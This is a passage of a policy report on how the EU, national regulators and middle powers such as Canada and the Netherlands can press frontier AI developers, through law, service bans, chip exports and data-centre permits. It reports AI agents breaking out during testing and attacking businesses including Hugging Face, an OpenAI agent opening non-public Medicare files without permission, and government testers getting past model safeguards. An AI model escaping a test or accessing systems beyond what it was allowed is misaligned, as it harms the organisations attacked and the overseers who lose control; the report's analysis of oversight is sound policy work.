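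According to Mondaq, the amended Act also has the AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most of the well-known chatbots. When the Office investigates such a system, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people there. The EU has shelved a separate plan for liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible for harm.

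### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who spoke to Euronews think the Act doesn't apply to the summer's accidents. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also warn that current rules leave out the testing phase, which they think leaves Europeans unprotected.

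The Commission disagrees. One of its officials accepted that the rules do not apply during a test, but said they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Commission's argument has some support in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. But that duty applies to companies that provide a model on the European market, and the model in a test may never go on sale. The exception for real-world testing is a weak basis for the Commission's view, because elsewhere in the Act the phrase refers to trials a company has planned, which would not seem to cover an agent that breaks out by accident.

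If the lawyers are right, the EU can do little about some of the times when a model is most dangerous, even though its law is the strongest of its kind. It could still ask a developer what it learned from an accident before the developer sells a later model. A country that copied the European law would have the same problem unless it changed the exemption.

### What developers have done differently

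The Act's clearest effect so far has been to give the Commission more information. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the rules have already forced companies to hand over information, though he declined to give AFP details. Developers also send the AI Office reports of serious incidents.

There is much less evidence that developers have changed how they train, test or release models because of the Act. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed after the accidents. A company whose agents have attacked other businesses also has its own reasons to tighten security. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found its three break-ins. It disclosed them at the end of July, a few days before the Commission could enforce the rules.

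The dates of new safety frameworks can help to distinguish European influence from Californian. The final code came out in July 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September, and it took effect in January 2026. A framework published since then may respond to both, so changes that the code requires and SB 53 does not are more useful evidence of European influence.

Google made one such change in September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53, when Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities that it tracks in its Frontier Safety Framework. Harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks in the code, which Google had agreed to sign less than two months earlier, and it falls outside the Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk. The timing makes European influence plausible but does not prove it, and Google DeepMind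 presented the addition as a product of its own research on manipulation. A company can also say it will track a risk without making its models any less manipulative.

Outside testing is even harder to attribute to the EU, because developers were already letting the British institute test their models by agreement. The Commission sent the companies guidance on how external evaluations should work along with its August requests, according to TVN24. It has also advised companies on how much time such evaluations need, according to Arab 48. If developers begin to give outside testers more time, this guidance would be one plausible reason. The Commission could check whether testers are getting more time by comparing reports on successive models.

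The best-documented recent release delay in Europe originated in the United States. AFP reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. It is unclear how useful that power would be if the US government forbade the developer to grant access.

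### Whether enforcement will yield to American pressure

Leicht, the best-known sceptic of the rules, calls the code's safety and security chapter a very effective tool for applying the Act, but he has doubts about enforcement under American pressure. He argues that the GDPR succeeded partly because mid-level officials settled the details before politicians took much notice, and companies had built their systems around the law by the time opposition grew. AI, by contrast, attracts political attention from the start. Leicht also questions whether the extra transparency is worth the effort, given what SB 53 already requires.

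An EU official told AFP anonymously that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump opposes regulation of AI, and European fines on technology companies have already angered Washington.

The EU's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, is a better guide to what the Commission does under pressure. The Commission has supervised platforms under that law since April 2023 and has reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It has fined only three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and Musk's X (€120 million). The two Chinese retailers account for 86 percent of the total. Three fines for different offences are too few to show whether the Commission is more lenient towards American companies.

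The Commission has also kept opening and pursuing cases against American companies. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reported that in December 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta did too little about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta rejects the finding. The maximum fine is 6 percent of annual revenue, or more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 figures. In the same week the Commission closed another case after Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content, so an investigation can change a company's conduct without ending in a fine.

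But these cases take a long time. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in 2024 and did not reach a preliminary finding until the end of 2026. A frontier developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The Commission has good reason to be careful, since its decisions must survive in court, but a developer that expects a case to last for years may prefer to release a model first and argue later.

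With its letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office has begun enforcement despite American opposition. Virkkunen pointed out in November that several US states are investigating too, which makes it harder to portray the European questions as an attack on American business. But answering questions is a small burden, so developers have no strong reason to ask Washington for help yet. The sceptics' prediction is about far more burdensome orders, such as to withdraw a leading model or delay its release, and the Commission has not yet issued one.

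## What developers did when single countries made demands

Some national governments have gone further than the European Commission's requests for information. Since 2023, authorities in Italy, South Korea, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have blocked an AI service or persuaded its owner to suspend it, and in most cases the company made changes in response. The authorities acted over personal data and sexual images, and relied mainly on privacy and internet laws older than ChatGPT.

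### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, used an emergency power under the GDPR to stop OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A data breach at OpenAI ten days earlier had drawn the regulator's attention. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts its other complaints, including false statements about real people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13. In response, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023).

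OpenAI's top managers were on a video call with the Garante within a week of the ban. On 11 April the authority set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by the end of the month to get the ban suspended. These included explaining publicly how it trained its models on personal data, letting people object, and asking Italian users their age. The other two were an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the ban.

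Some of the changes reached people outside Italy. The Garante had asked for the objection tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could have offered them there alone. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) reports that the age gate was for Italian users, a control for keeping conversations out of training was for Europeans, and the new information page was open to anyone. In a statement carried by ANSA (2023), the Garante also said that some of the extra information was available outside Europe. Three days before the service returned, OpenAI gave all its users a setting that keeps their chats out of training. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* doesn't mention Italy, so only the timing suggests a connection.

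None of this required OpenAI to retrain a model. The company warned that the "technical complexity" of its models might prevent it from correcting false statements about a person, and told people to ask for deletion instead. Lewis Silkin noted that nobody had settled whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for the data it had already used.

The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not carrying out the information campaign. OpenAI challenged the whole decision. If the Garante was right, the company met the conditions for getting its Italian users back but failed to meet one that was due after they returned.

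In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator when its conduct affects several countries. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over then. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling by legal scholars, casts doubt on whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the subsidiary existed. If it can't, a company could escape pending fines across Europe by opening one office.

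Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations of ChatGPT. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian fine was the only final decision by any European data protection authority about the launch period. The temporary ban led to changes in the product in four weeks, while the formal case took three years and left no penalty in place.

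Ireland has had some success without fines, even with demands about how models are trained. In 2024 its regulator took X, Elon Musk's social network, to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Meta postponed similar plans for almost a year, then went ahead with clearer notices and better ways to object. Leaving out European posts changes a model for users everywhere but probably doesn't make them any safer. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which gives it an advantage that Canada lacks.

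### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

The Chinese developer DeepSeek began offering its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. A month later, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission concluded that the app broke Korean privacy law and that fixing it would take time. The commission recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek removed the app from Korean app stores on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the commission believed this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service. People who already had the app could still use it.

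In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data abroad without consent, possibly from about 1.5 million people, and had passed on what users typed to Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. By then the company had fixed several of the problems. On 17 March, after the commission raised the matter, it began letting users keep their data out of training, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also blocked the transfers to Volcano from 10 April and added an age check.

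Downloads of DeepSeek's app in Korea resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says that the company accepted only part of the commission's recommendations. DeepSeek added a separate section on Korea to its privacy policy, so at least that change applied only there. The commission had also told DeepSeek to delete the text it had already sent to Volcano, but could not yet confirm the deletion. Koreans could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

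DeepSeek responded very differently in Italy, where it told the Garante that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante banned it at the end of January 2025, and the ban was still in force more than a year later. Market size is a poor explanation for the difference, because Italy has more people than South Korea. DeepSeek may have found the Korean approach easier to accept, since the commission proposed a pause and a way to resume service before it ordered anything. Or it may have feared that cooperating with Italy would strengthen the case of the dozen or so other European authorities investigating it. Comparing one company's behavior in two countries can't show which explanation is right.

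### Grok and sexualised images

In early January 2026, users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and to Grok's developer, xAI, on 3 and 8 January (The Vibes, *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok*, 2026). In its replies, X relied on users to report abuse, which the regulator said failed to address the risks in the tool's design (statement quoted in Marketing-Interactive, 2026). xAI had meanwhile restricted image generation to paying subscribers (BOL News, *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content*, 2026).

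Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. Ng and Tarigan (2026) report in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that they were the first countries to block it. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. All three governments relied on existing law. Indonesia used its rules for online platforms, Malaysia its communications law, and the Philippines its cybercrime laws. According to a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS (2026), the governments presented the blocks as conditional, to be lifted once the companies obeyed local law and built in stronger safeguards.

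Britain investigated X instead of blocking it. Its media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal inquiry on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Two days later X announced that Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for all users worldwide. X also said it would stop people from generating such images of real people in places where the law forbids them. Neither change can be credited to one government, because India, the European Commission and California were also pressing the company that fortnight.

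Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks. Indonesia did so after X sent a written commitment, which a ministry official called "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to APSN (2026). APSN's report is dated 1 February, three weeks after the block, but ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access about a week earlier. In Britain, Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images because of the way the Online Safety Act covers chatbots, so its inquiry was limited to what happened on X.

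### Australia and the Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the matter reached a parliamentary hearing in October. The incident is more relevant to the dangers of frontier AI than a badly written privacy notice, because the agent accessed the files without permission.

Australian law doesn't cover such an event well. To prove the federal crime of unauthorised access to restricted data, prosecutors must show that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard when software gained the access and its developer learned of it later. If files contain personal information, privacy law makes the body that holds them mainly responsible for protecting them and for notifying people after a serious breach. A parliamentary committee can make a company explain itself at a public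 hearing, but it can't order the company to change a model or hold back the next one.

### When the demand was a bill

Large platforms have threatened to withdraw services, or withdrawn them, when a country tried to make them pay for news. In February 2021, Australia's parliament passed a bargaining code under which the government could make a platform negotiate payments with news publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Facebook blocked news there a week before the law passed, and also took down the pages of some health and emergency services.

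The government then amended the bill so that the minister had to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it. News returned to Facebook eight days after the block began. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers, together worth roughly A$200 million a year by common estimates, and the government did not apply the code to either company. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced it would not renew its deals.

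Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023 and gave ministers less room to exempt a platform that had made its own deals. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users from 1 August. During that month's wildfires, people fleeing Yellowknife could not share news reports on either platform. The block was still in place two years later. Google also threatened to remove news, but agreed in November 2023 to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The government had earlier estimated Google's share at C$172 million.

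The companies responded differently because news was worth different amounts to them. Losing news makes a search engine worse, whereas Meta said news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. In the firm's-choice model, Meta's loss from leaving was close to zero because it could give up news in Canada and keep its Canadian users and advertisers, much as an AI developer could withhold only its newest model. The comparison is limited, though, because the news laws required a payment that other countries might then want too, and a safety rule can cost a developer far less than C$100 million a year.

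### Influence without compulsion in the United Kingdom

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test models before release, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since arranged voluntary access with each company. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the large developers had not yet given pre-release access. By the end of that year the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Access still depends on what each company chooses to provide. Google reportedly gave the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 only after releasing it to the public.

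In a typical test, the developer gives the institute an early version of the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that testers can see what the model can do before they test how well the safeguards work. The testers ask it about dangerous biology and chemistry, set it hacking tasks and try to get past its refusals. The institute then sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

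The institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found an attack, because a patch for that attack alone would have left similar ones open. Both companies had reason to present the cooperation as a success, but their accounts identify specific faults and repairs. The EU's law has yet to produce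 such examples for frontier models. The repairs also protect users outside Britain, since the companies use the same safeguards in many countries. Neither company described delaying a release or training a model differently.

The two Californian companies likely cooperate because the institute gives them free help from specialists in weapons and hacking, some with security clearances. Google DeepMind's presence in London doesn't explain their cooperation. Canada could try to offer the same help, but a developer close to a release has time for only a few outside testers, and a second institute that ran the same tests would add little.

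### Which demands worked

| Case | Demand | Response | Time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Privacy information, right to object, age gate | Mostly complied | 29 days | Partly beyond Italy |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Consent and limits on data transfers | Partly complied | 72 days | At least partly local |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Obey European privacy law | Refused | Ban still in force after a year | None known |
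| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Stop sexualised images | Promised safeguards | Two to three weeks | Partly worldwide |
| Australia and Facebook, 2021 | Pay publishers | Blocked news, then paid | Eight days | Local |
| Canada and Google, 2023 | Pay publishers | Paid less than the government had estimated | Five months | Local |
| Canada and Meta, 2023 | Pay publishers | Blocked news | Still blocked after two years | Local |
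| UK institute, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Fix weak safeguards (a request) | Fixed some | Varied | Probably worldwide |

Companies mostly did what governments asked when they could comply by adding a form, a filter or a notice to an existing product. Nobody in these cases asked a developer to retrain a frontier model, give up a planned release or spend a noticeable share of its profit. The record therefore supports the earlier reasoning about duties that are cheap to meet, but it doesn't show how companies would respond to expensive ones.

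Blocking a service, or threatening to, worked quickly when the company wanted to return and knew what it had to do. OpenAI acted within weeks to end the Italian ban, though it was still contesting the fine years later. X sent Malaysia two inadequate replies before the block and offered better safeguards afterwards. But a ban did not change DeepSeek's conduct in Italy, and Meta itself blocked news in Canada. Governments could also accept the effects of these bans, since an Indonesian without Grok could use ChatGPT. The British institute obtained fixes without making threats, as did Canadian ministers who pressed OpenAI for changes after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

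Hardly any of this concerns catastrophic risk. The main exception is the British tests, which developers join voluntarily. The Medicare case involved an agent acting without permission, but the stakes were far lower than in an attack on a power grid. No middle power has yet used a ban to demand better protection against biological weapons or loss of control. Such a demand would be harder to enforce. A regulator can see for itself whether Grok still undresses people in images, but it needs experts and access to find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

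These well-known cases are also not a random sample. Journalists write about countries that block a chatbot but rarely about those that send a letter and get no reply. The European investigations of ChatGPT that ended without a decision would be easy to miss if Italy's had not become famous. Quiet compliance also goes unnoticed, so the well-known cases could make national demands look either more or less effective than they are. Regulators also have reason to publicise their successes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025), the Korean commission issued its concluding finding on DeepSeek during the final round of a competition for the year's best examples of proactive administration.

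## Chips, electricity and data centres as leverage

A developer can stop selling in a country whose rules it dislikes, but it cannot train a model without chips and electricity. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make things that producers of advanced AI chips need, and Canada has power, land and a cold climate. In theory, a government could withhold these supplies until developers adopted a particular safety practice. None appears to have tried, so the best evidence comes from cases where states withheld machines, chemicals or power for other reasons.

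### Who makes what

Nvidia and other AI chip designers mostly leave manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. It prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines for this, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The finished processor is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Japan supplies much of the rest of what a chip factory needs, including photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats a wafer before printing.

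| Product | Main suppliers | Share of world sales | Main legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Export licences, investment review, emergency control |
| Chips made to order | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70% | Export licences, approval of factories abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80% together | Export licences, approval of technology transfers |
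| Machines that coat wafers with photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% | Export licences, investment review |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | About half together | Export licences, investment review |

These shares are rounded industry estimates for 2025, except for ASML's. SK Hynix had more than half of the memory market that year, and the American company Micron had most of the share not held by the two Korean firms.

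Export licensing is the most direct of these powers, because the government can refuse a shipment or attach conditions to it. EU law lets a member state control exports for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch minister could perhaps argue that unsafe AI threatens public security, though ASML might well challenge that in court.

Investment review is a defensive power that lets a government stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a supplier. Chatham House recommends that middle powers use it to protect AI-related companies. In November 2022, Britain ordered the Dutch-based chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had already bought. Such an order can keep a useful company in the country, but it doesn't impose any duty on an AI developer in California.

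Governments have mostly used their chip controls to support American policy towards China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and IO+ reports that the Dutch controls of 2023 on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines followed American pressure. Japan restricted 23 types of chip-making equipment in the same year. But Taiwan acted for its own reasons in September 2025, when it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its diplomatic office there. It suspended them within days, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa had much less power to retaliate than the United States would have.

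### What a cut-off would do

Suppose the Dutch government said it would stop ASML's exports until American developers ran a certain test of whether their models help with biological weapons. ASML sells its machines to TSMC, Samsung and other chipmakers, which supply Nvidia, which supplies the cloud companies that rent computing power to developers such as OpenAI. The ban would first hurt companies in Taiwan and South Korea, two middle powers whose support the Netherlands would want.

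Withholding new chipmaking machines would have little effect on frontier developers for a long time. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and TSMC would still have all the machines it had bought. Withholding maintenance would work faster, but IO+ reports that even if Chinese factories were cut off from ASML's engineers, their output of usable chips would not decline for 12 to 18 months. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they could release several in that time. Chipmakers can also prepare for a ban, and two Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

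Restricting exports can drive customers to other suppliers, as Japan's dispute with South Korea shows. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. It cited security, but most observers saw the move as retaliation for a Korean court ruling on wartime forced labour. The chipmakers kept their factories running and found other sources, some of them in South Korea, and Japanese exporters of hydrogen fluoride lost much of their Korean business. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new Korean president had proposed a settlement. Nobody can replace ASML that quickly, but a cut-off would give the United States and China a strong reason to pay for an alternative.

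The supplier's own losses could be very large. TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America, and chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025. Taiwan also depends on American weapons for its defence. For comparison, IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief expects a full ban on servicing its machines in China to reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be more than €4.5 billion a year, even though the ban would affect only part of its business with one country.

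A cut-off also affects careful and careless developers alike, because they buy the same chips. A government could instead grant export licences only for chips that go to developers who run the test. South Korea would then have to trace its memory chips through a packaging plant in Taiwan, an American chip designer and a cloud company to whichever developer is renting the computers that month. It would also have to judge whether that developer had run the test properly, which would require the same experts and access as a regulator that controls sales needs.

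Most existing proposals for using the chip supply chain as leverage aim at something other than safety. A plan from the research group Forethought would have middle powers threaten to send chips and equipment to China unless the United States gives them continued access to frontier AI. Its author admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. Even if the threat worked, the middle powers would have used their leverage to get more powerful models, and they would need something else to offer in exchange for safer ones.

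### American reach over foreign machines

The United States claims authority over many goods that never enter its territory. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, US export controls cover certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains. The rule led TSMC, which makes its chips in Taiwan, to stop taking orders from the Chinese company Huawei in 2020.

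The rule can block sales but cannot compel them, so Washington couldn't use it to get machines delivered to TSMC if the Netherlands withheld them. Washington could, however, stop ASML from making new EUV machines for anyone by cutting off its American parts, including the light sources ASML builds in San Diego.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would extend this authority. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of certain DUV machines to China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies servicing as the main gap the bill would close, since ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to maintain machines in Chinese factories, while their American competitors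 are not.

The Dutch government has formally rejected the US bill to curb ASML sales. Its trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Netherlands is therefore already struggling to keep control of its export policy, which makes a new confrontation over AI safety less likely.

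### Nexperia

The Dutch government took emergency powers over the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which means suppliers generally need a licence to sell it American technology. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials later warned the Dutch to expect further measures unless Nexperia removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. At the end of September 2025 Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies owned by listed firms.

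On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law unused since 1952. The act let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). His order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*). The minister said Zhang had improperly moved money, technology and knowledge abroad.

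A week later, in a separate case that other Nexperia directors had brought, a Dutch court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

China answered by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but sends most of them to a factory in Dongguan to be cut and packaged, so a vital part of the company was beyond the reach of the Dutch order. Honda had to stop making some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, and Nissan cut production at two factories.

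Presidents Trump and Xi settled the immediate crisis at a meeting in late October. China agreed to allow the chips to be exported, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, fifty days after issuing it, and called this a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill (Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)). The American suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

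Nexperia has stayed divided. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of its management and found that the split had severely disrupted production (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). In November the court ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). The court-appointed managers say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them.

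An old law let the Dutch government take control of a company's headquarters at once, but the government could not make a factory in Dongguan ship chips. ASML would be easier to control because it assembles its machines in the Netherlands, though it also depends on foreign parts, including American light sources. Dutch aims were also much simpler than an AI safety demand would be. Karremans wanted to keep technology and production in Europe, and he could check whether machines and money were leaving. Even so, he had to give up his order after seven weeks, and only a deal between Washington and Beijing got the chips moving.

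### Electricity, land and permits

Canada makes none of the products in the table, but it has a lot of what a data centre needs. Chatham House says the power needed to train frontier models is doubling every year. It thinks electricity could plausibly become the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States, and that energy may offer middle powers their greatest leverage. OpenCanada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* makes a similar argument, citing ASML as the example of how a small country can become hard to do without.

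Canada's federal budget of November 2026 counts more than 200 data-centre projects in the pipeline, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). The largest project that the budget highlights is Bell Canada's planned 1.2-gigawatt, $52.5 billion site in Saskatchewan. Companies often apply in several places and build in one, so the pipeline is a poor forecast of how many will be built. In 2025 developers in Alberta asked for more power than the province had ever used at once, and the grid operator limited new large connections to 1,200 megawatts until it could add more supply.

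Canada could also use the electricity it exports as leverage. Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on power for three American states in March 2025, during the trade war. The next day, President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge within hours. Conditions on new data centres would probably provoke less anger, because they take nothing away from existing American customers.

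The provinces already choose who gets power. In Quebec, any new connection of 5 megawatts or more needs the energy minister's approval, and British Columbia makes AI data centres compete for a fixed amount of electricity. The provinces set up these schemes to ration power and favour projects with local benefits, not to make AI models safer.

In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a Quebec premier who had caused a restaurant owner to lose his liquor licence because the man had posted bail for Jehovah's Witnesses. The court held that officials must use a licensing power for the purposes of the law that created it, which limits what they could demand of data centres under the present rules. A province that wanted to impose safety conditions on data centres would be wise to pass a law that explicitly allows them.

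The federal government could attach conditions when it reviews a foreign investment on national security grounds, but a developer that rents space from Bell might never face such a review. Ottawa could also write security requirements into the guarantees and purchase agreements it plans to use to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. Those requirements would mainly affect Canadian firms, though, and none of them is a frontier developer.

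### What a permit could require

Security is the most natural condition to attach to a data centre permit, because it concerns the building itself. The permit could require guards, background checks on staff and strong protection for any model weights on site, though these measures would not protect copies stored elsewhere.

Another condition could require the operator to tell the government who is renting large amounts of computing power, and whether a tenant has started a training run above a compute threshold. This would give Canada early information about models that have not gone on sale, which a law on sales cannot easily provide. A third condition could require a tested way to shut the site down in an emergency. Utilities can already disconnect large customers to protect the grid. Cutting the power would stop a dangerous training run in Saskatchewan, but not a finished model with copies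 elsewhere.

None of this would make a developer test its models better. To do that, the permit would have to restrict the site to companies that follow certain safety practices wherever they train their models. Such a condition could change how developers behave worldwide, but a developer that objected could build somewhere else.

### Could developers build elsewhere?

Singapore's experience suggests that many companies would build data centres elsewhere if a country restricted them. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power and land. Over the next few years, a huge data-centre industry grew up just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, partly to serve Singapore. But when Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022, companies competed for a small amount of capacity despite its strict efficiency standards. They were willing to meet conditions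 for a location they particularly wanted.

Cheap electricity alone won't make Canada that kind of location. Bell's site would use about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power, so a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour would save $210 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the cost of building the site. But if investors expect a return of 8 percent a year, a finished site that waits a year for electricity costs them about $4.2 billion, twenty times the annual saving. A province that can connect a data centre a year sooner than Texas could therefore ask for a lot in return, though a safety review that took a year would cancel the advantage.

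Canada's leverage also depends on whether a data centre is used to train models or to serve customers. A developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, and the Gulf states are offering cheap energy and money. But it can't use computers in Johor or Texas to serve a Canadian bank or hospital that must keep its data in the country. It needs computers in Canada for that, though it can still train the model elsewhere.

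Once a company has built a data centre, it can no longer threaten to build it elsewhere. The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem in 1971 for mines and oil wells and called it the obsolescing bargain, because the terms a company wins before it invests tend to get worse afterwards. Canada could likewise tighten its rules once data centres are built. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a developer could put its next generation of chips in another country. Companies that expect stricter rules will also ask for guarantees before they build.

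Canada may prefer to ask for access to frontier models rather than for safety. Forethought recommends that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, and argues that AI companies would benefit too, because sites abroad would strengthen their position against the US government. Chatham House also advises bargaining for access, as the United Arab Emirates did when it joined the American Stargate data-centre project. Canada's federal and provincial governments also want the jobs and investment, which makes it harder for them to refuse a project over how its tenants test their models.

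### Researchers

Canada trained or employed many of the people behind modern AI, including Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. It cannot use export licences to keep them, because its constitution gives every citizen the right to leave the country. American companies can also pay far more than Canadian universities. Chatham House says a steady stream of British AI researchers moved to the United States after Google bought DeepMind for around $500 million.

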